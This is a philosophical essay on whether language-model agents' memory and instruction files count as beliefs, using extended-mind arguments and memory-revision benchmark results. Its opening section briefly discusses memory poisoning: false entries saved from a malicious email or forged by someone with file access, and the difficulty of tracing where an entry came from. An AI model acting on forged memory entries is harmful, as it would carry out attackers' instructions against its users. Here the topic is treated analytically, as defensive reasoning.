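Clark describes Otto becoming cautious about his notebook in general, but caution can be more selective. Clark's 2015 paper discusses Pritchard's character Temp, who relies on a faulty thermometer without knowing that a hidden helper adjusts the room to match it. Clark imagines that the helper takes Wednesdays off. Temp notices that his plans tend to fail on Wednesdays and stops trusting the thermometer on that day only. Otto could similarly distrust one page in unfamiliar handwriting and still rely on the others. If automatic endorsement applies to each entry separately, only the information on that page would stop being among his beliefs.

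How much of the file the agent has reason to doubt depends on how the false entry got there. If the agent saved the entry after reading a malicious email, it has reason to doubt anything else it saved from that email, but not a correction that a developer gave it last week. If a stranger had access to the whole file, one forged line is a reason to doubt every line. The agent would then need signatures or a clean copy to tell which entries are sound.

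An agent can limit its suspicion to one source only if it knows which entries came from there, and Dash and colleagues found that current systems can't reliably track this. Even with accurate labels, distrusting a whole source can remove useful entries. In Karunanidhi's test with harmless untrusted entries, about 94% of the entries labeled untrusted were harmless. If the agent learned the deployment rule from a tool that reads the team's own documentation, distrusting everything from tools would remove the rule along with any forgeries.

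## Whether meeting the conditions is enough for belief

Even if the team has protected the memory file and the deployment rule in it meets all four conditions, a critic can deny that the agent believes the rule, because Clark and Chalmers's list may be incomplete. Sterelny wanted to add security against deception. Daniel Weiskopf wants to add a condition that locking or signing the file can't satisfy.

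### Beliefs that change together

In *Patrolling the mind's boundaries*, Weiskopf argues that a person's beliefs normally change together. Someone who believes that Sam and Max are married will usually believe that they live at the same address, and will probably revise the belief about their address after hearing that they have split up. Weiskopf calls this informational integration and considers it part of what makes a state a belief. Knowing what people believe is useful largely because it lets us predict how they will respond to news.

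Weiskopf's main example is Waldo, whose memory fails only occasionally. Waldo writes in his notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street. He later learns that the museum has been replaced by a bypass, and he remembers this without writing it down. If he also believed in his head that the museum's café makes a good latte, he would drop that belief or change it to the past tense. The notebook entry doesn't change, so Weiskopf concludes that it isn't one of Waldo's beliefs.

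A defender of the extended mind can reply that the entry stopped counting as a belief when Waldo heard the news, even though its wording didn't change. If he opened the notebook now, he would reject the address, so the entry no longer meets the condition of automatic endorsement.

That reply doesn't work for another of Weiskopf's cases, in which Otto has written the museum's address on page 10 and a note that it was demolished on page 20. Otto could read page 10, accept it and set off for a museum that no longer exists. If both entries are beliefs, he believes both that the museum is on 53rd Street and that it is gone, and Weiskopf doesn't see how we could predict what he would do. Contradictions like this are more likely in a bigger notebook, because its owner is less likely to remember what is already in it.

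An agent can be in Waldo's position or Otto's. If a user mentions on Thursday that the team has closed the release branch, the current instance is like Waldo and can disregard the rule in its file. But Waldo usually remembers the news later, while Friday's instance will have only the old rule unless Thursday's instance corrects the file. If Thursday's instance saves the news in a separate note instead, Friday's instance is like Otto with his two pages.

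### How well agents revise their memory

Ordinary search handles outdated entries badly. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) stored successive versions of facts, such as which team a cyclist rides for, and then asked for the current one. A search by similarity ranked an outdated version first for 53% of 468 questions, because every version names the cyclist and matches the question about equally well. Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but for 97.4% of questions the top five results still included both a current and an outdated version.

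Outdated versions lower accuracy even when they rank below the top result. Murshed compared two stores that returned the same top result for every question and differed only in whether they also returned outdated versions. When the text showed no dates, the outdated versions lowered the accuracy of two language models by 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, found similar harm even when models were told how to identify the newest version. They gave two small Qwen models four numbered statements, always including the newest version of the fact, and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the other three statements were irrelevant. When an outdated version replaced one of the irrelevant statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for the smaller model and 87.8% for the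 larger. The outdated version often matched what the models had learned in training, which may explain part of the drop. An old deployment rule that matched common practice could mislead an agent for the same reason.

Software can avoid the problem by overwriting an old entry when a new one arrives, but it has to recognise that both are about the same fact. In Murshed's tests, with a program that matched full names, the store returned the current version first for 97.2% of questions. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the figure fell to 16.9%. A program that matched approximate spellings against a list of full names reached 71.4%. Marking an old entry as outdated is also not enough if searches ignore the mark, which Murshed found is the default in Graphiti, a memory system already in use.

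Weiskopf demands more than overwriting, because Waldo's news undermines the old information indirectly, without supplying a new address. Chao and colleagues tested both kinds of change. In some of their scenarios, new information replaces the old, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for an apartment in Portland. In others, it undermines the old information indirectly, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg and doesn't mention cycling.

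The table compares Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best existing model in the test, with CUPMEM, a prototype that the researchers built on the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. Gemini had the whole history in its context window. As soon as new information arrives, CUPMEM searches for entries it might affect and decides whether each is still current.

| What the user asks | Gemini, replaced | Gemini, undermined | CUPMEM, replaced | CUPMEM, undermined |
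|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the old information still holds | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Something that assumes it still holds | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| For help that depends on the change | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

CUPMEM scored 68.0% overall, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o-mini alone, so revising entries when new information arrives can help a great deal. Existing memory systems rarely do this. LightMem, the best of the five that Chao and colleagues tested, recalled the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those entries for updating.

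*PACMI* (2026) proposes recording how entries depend on each other, so that software can follow a change from one entry to the next. But its test supplied the links between existing entries, and working out such links is much of what Weiskopf thinks people do effortlessly.

Weiskopf doesn't say how much revision is enough. He requires it only in typical cases and accepts that people are far from consistent. Most of these memory systems don't meet even that standard. CUPMEM comes closer. It identified most outdated entries when asked about them, but applied the change in fewer than half of the practical tasks. Models released since the spring may do better.

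The objection therefore applies to particular memory systems, not to memory files in general. Weiskopf allows that Waldo could go through his notebook and correct every affected page, by whatever method: "It matters that updates happen". He thinks hardly anyone, and perhaps nobody, does this. That doubt doesn't carry over to agents, because a program can go through the whole file every night. OpenAI and AWS already offer background merging, which is a step in that direction. An agent whose clean-up pass reliably caught the closed release branch would meet Weiskopf's demand, even though Otto doesn't.

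### Coupling and borrowed meaning

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that being closely connected to a mind doesn't make something part of it. Khan and Lipizzi apply this objection to agents, arguing that a store may only be supplying information to the agent's thinking from outside, however fast, reliable or tight the connection. A trading agent may receive new prices every millisecond, but nobody concludes that the stock exchange is part of its mind.

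Chalmers, in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, replies that this misreads the argument. He and Clark inferred that the notebook is part of Otto's mind from the Parity Principle, which concerns the role the notebook plays, and not from Otto's constant use of it. Khan and Lipizzi give a similar answer, but add that it depends on functionalism, the view that a state counts as a particular mental state because of the role it plays. The objection still holds against anyone who treats reliable loading alone as proof of belief.

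Adams and Aizawa also doubt that a single science could cover brains and notebooks, because the two work so differently. Human memory shows regular patterns, such as better recall of the first and last items in a list, which they don't expect to find in people's use of notebooks. Clark answers that a science can group things with different mechanisms, and suspects that processes inside the head differ from each other just as much. A model's weights don't work like a brain either, so someone who requires human mechanisms for belief would have to deny that agents have any beliefs, whether in their files or in their weights.

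Adams and Aizawa's other main argument is that thoughts have meaning of their own, and that a process without any such meaning isn't thinking. Written words mean what they do because people have conventions for using them, so on this view the words get their meaning from minds.

Clark doubts that this distinction is clear, but argues that it wouldn't rule out Otto's notebook even if it were. People can solve a logic problem by picturing overlapping circles, which stand for sets only by convention, and the picturing is clearly part of their thinking. He also imagines Martians whose brains store images of printed words and read them when needed. We would surely count those images as part of a Martian's memory. So at most we can require that stored symbols, when their owner uses them, connect with states that have their own meaning, as Otto's entries do when he reads them.

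Clark's reply therefore relies on a reader whose thoughts have meaning of their own, and a language model may not be one. Adams and Aizawa suspect that only brains can produce such meaning. If they are right, the deployment rule means something only to people, even after the model has read it, but then the agent doesn't believe anything it learned in training either. If a model's internal states do have their own meaning, the rule connects with them as Otto's entries connect with his thoughts. Either way, the argument is no reason to treat the file differently from the weights. The general question of whether language models understand anything remains, and a test of memory files can't answer it.

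### Believing only that the file has the answer

One objection is that an agent believes only that its notes cover deployment, and forms a belief about branches when it reads them. Clark answered the same two-step objection about Otto by pointing out that nobody describes Inga as believing only that the museum's address is in her memory, and forming a belief about the address when she recalls it.

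Some agents state the first step, writing something like "I'll check my notes on deployment" before they open a file. This shows little by itself, because Inga might say "Let me think, where is it?" and we would still say she knew the address. Models' statements about what influences them are also often wrong.

An index of the agent's notes gives the sceptic better evidence. Saha's agent consulted its memory store only when the scaffold had inserted such a list. If that pattern holds beyond Saha's few runs, what the agent knew about its notes helps explain why it opened them. Clark dismissed the extra step in Inga's case because it explained nothing, and that reason would not apply to the agent.

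According to the objection, the agent believes *only* that its notes have the answer. But a person can know a phone number and also be aware of knowing it, so Clark and Chalmers could say that the agent has both a standing belief about the branch and a belief about its notes. The two-step description also doesn't fit an instruction file that the scaffold loads, because the agent never decides to look at it.

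### Restricting the mind to current thoughts

Brie Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, avoids Clark's reply by treating Inga and Otto alike. She agrees that Otto's entries play the same role as standing beliefs in his head, so if those beliefs are part of his mind, the notebook is too. But she holds that only occurrent states, such as a thought someone is having now, are strictly part of anyone's mind. Standing beliefs, on her view, are mental in a derivative sense, because they can become such thoughts or shape them.

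One of her reasons is that standing beliefs add nothing to explanations of behaviour. The notebook affects where Otto walks only by giving him a thought about the street. If Twin Otto misread the "51st" in his notebook as "53rd", he would walk to the same street as Otto, even though their notebook entries differ.

This seems right for a single deployment, where what matters is how the model interprets the rule as it writes the command. But if a team wants to know why fifty separate instances all deployed from release, the explanation has to mention the file, because what one instance was processing doesn't explain what the others did. Gertler could answer that the file is only a shared cause, just as the pavement under Otto's feet is a cause of his walk. But unlike the pavement, the file explains the deployments through its content.

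She also objects that people who share a notebook would share beliefs. Suppose Otto has a twin, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease, and both write in one notebook and trust every line of it. On Clark and Chalmers's view, each entry is a single belief that both twins hold. Ingo has the same access to it as Otto, so Davies's worry about special access arises again. For agents, this sharing is routine because one instruction file can serve many instances at once. If each instance is a believer, the instances share beliefs just as Otto and Ingo do. If the believer is the larger system of model, scaffold and files, the instances are parts of it, and the problem arises only when separate agents use the same file.

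Clark and Chalmers warned that limiting the self to its current thoughts would threaten its continuity. Gertler answers by comparing thoughts to cars, which can belong together because one factory made them, even though the factory isn't a car. For an agent, the weights, scaffold and files would be the factory, and the passing states of its instances would be the cars. Strictly speaking, the agent would have no mind between Tuesday night and Thursday morning, when no instance is running.

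Chalmers is content if Otto's entries are as mental as ordinary standing beliefs. That would be enough for the deployment rule too, because Gertler's argument gives no reason to consider the rule less mental than Inga's beliefs while she is asleep.

### An argument that doesn't need Otto

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that language-model agents have beliefs. They count an agent's files as part of the agent from the start, rather than comparing them to a notebook, and ask what the main theories of belief require. Their main example is the group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in Smallville, a simulated town. The software records what each agent observes as sentences in a "memory stream", selects the relevant ones and has a model plan the agent's day from them. One agent planned a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in town and asked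 what activities they would like.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that, for such an agent, believing something consists of having a sentence in its memory stream that states it. They then compare this view with several theories.

| Theory | What believing something requires | Do these agents qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositionalism | A tendency to act as if it were true, given one's desires | Yes |
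| Interpretationism | Behaviour that makes sense as that of a rational agent who believes it | Yes |
| Representationalism | A representation that says so and has the right effects | Yes |
| Dispositionalism that includes experience | The same tendencies, plus a tendency to have certain conscious experiences | Only as borderline cases, if they aren't conscious |
| Psychofunctionalism | A state with the role that the science of human thinking gives to belief | Perhaps not |

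The argument needs neither the Parity Principle nor past endorsement, but it still matters whether a memory is available and consulted. Smallville's software regularly feeds relevant memories into the agents' plans, so a sentence in the memory stream affects what an agent tends to do. A saved note that no instance would ever open has no such effect, so a dispositionalist has no reason to call it a belief.

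Updating matters too. For representationalism, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use three conditions from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, including that everyday generalisations about beliefs and desires are largely true of the system. Weiskopf would include the generalisation that people stop believing a building is at an address once they learn that it is gone. If he is right, the poor results of most memory systems also weaken the representationalist part of the argument.

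Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest a condition that rules out puppets. A marionette can move as if it had beliefs, but an explanation of each movement has to include the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. A developer who writes "Deploy from the release branch" is a little like a puppeteer for that one choice. But the agent isn't a marionette, because it works out most of its other steps without anyone having thought about them beforehand.

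### Files that the agent never looks up

If the file is part of the agent from the start, it may not be *extended* memory. Following Katalin Farkas, Chalmers came to think that his and Clark's original thesis was too easy to satisfy. For example, Clark describes a woman called Diva who loses the ability to do division after minor brain damage and regains it through an external silicon circuit connected to her brain. Even leading opponents of the extended mind, including Adams, Aizawa and Rupert, accept that such a circuit could be part of her thinking.

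Chalmers therefore restates the thesis to cover only what people make part of their minds "via perception and action". Otto sees his notebook and writes in it, but Diva doesn't look at her circuit or operate it, so the restated thesis doesn't cover her case.

Under this definition, a note that the agent writes and later opens with a tool is a good candidate for extended memory, because writing and opening the note are actions and reading it is at least something like perception. But when the scaffold loads a file that a developer wrote, the agent does nothing to get it. Whether the agent still perceives the file depends on what we treat as the counterpart of Otto.

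If the agent is the current instance, the rule in its memory file reaches it as text in the context window, as a user's message does. Clark says that Diva's would be a case of the extended mind if her circuit sent its results through her sense organs, and the loaded file resembles that version of her case. But arriving in the context window can't be enough for perception, because the model's own earlier words also reach it that way at every step, and it would be odd to say that it perceives its own train of thought.

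If the larger system takes Otto's place, loading the file only moves information from one part of that system to another. The file is then internal memory, like Diva's original circuit.

Memory that doesn't have to be looked up is easier to defend as a place for beliefs. Chalmers thinks the strongest objection to the extended mind is that perception and action mark the mind's boundary, so anything a person has to look up is outside it. His best answer is to give up that boundary, because the notebook's entries explain Otto's actions much as ordinary beliefs would. The objection applies to notes that the agent has to open, but not to the developer's instruction file, which the larger system loads without having to look it up. However, that file is less like Otto's notebook than the agent's own notes are.
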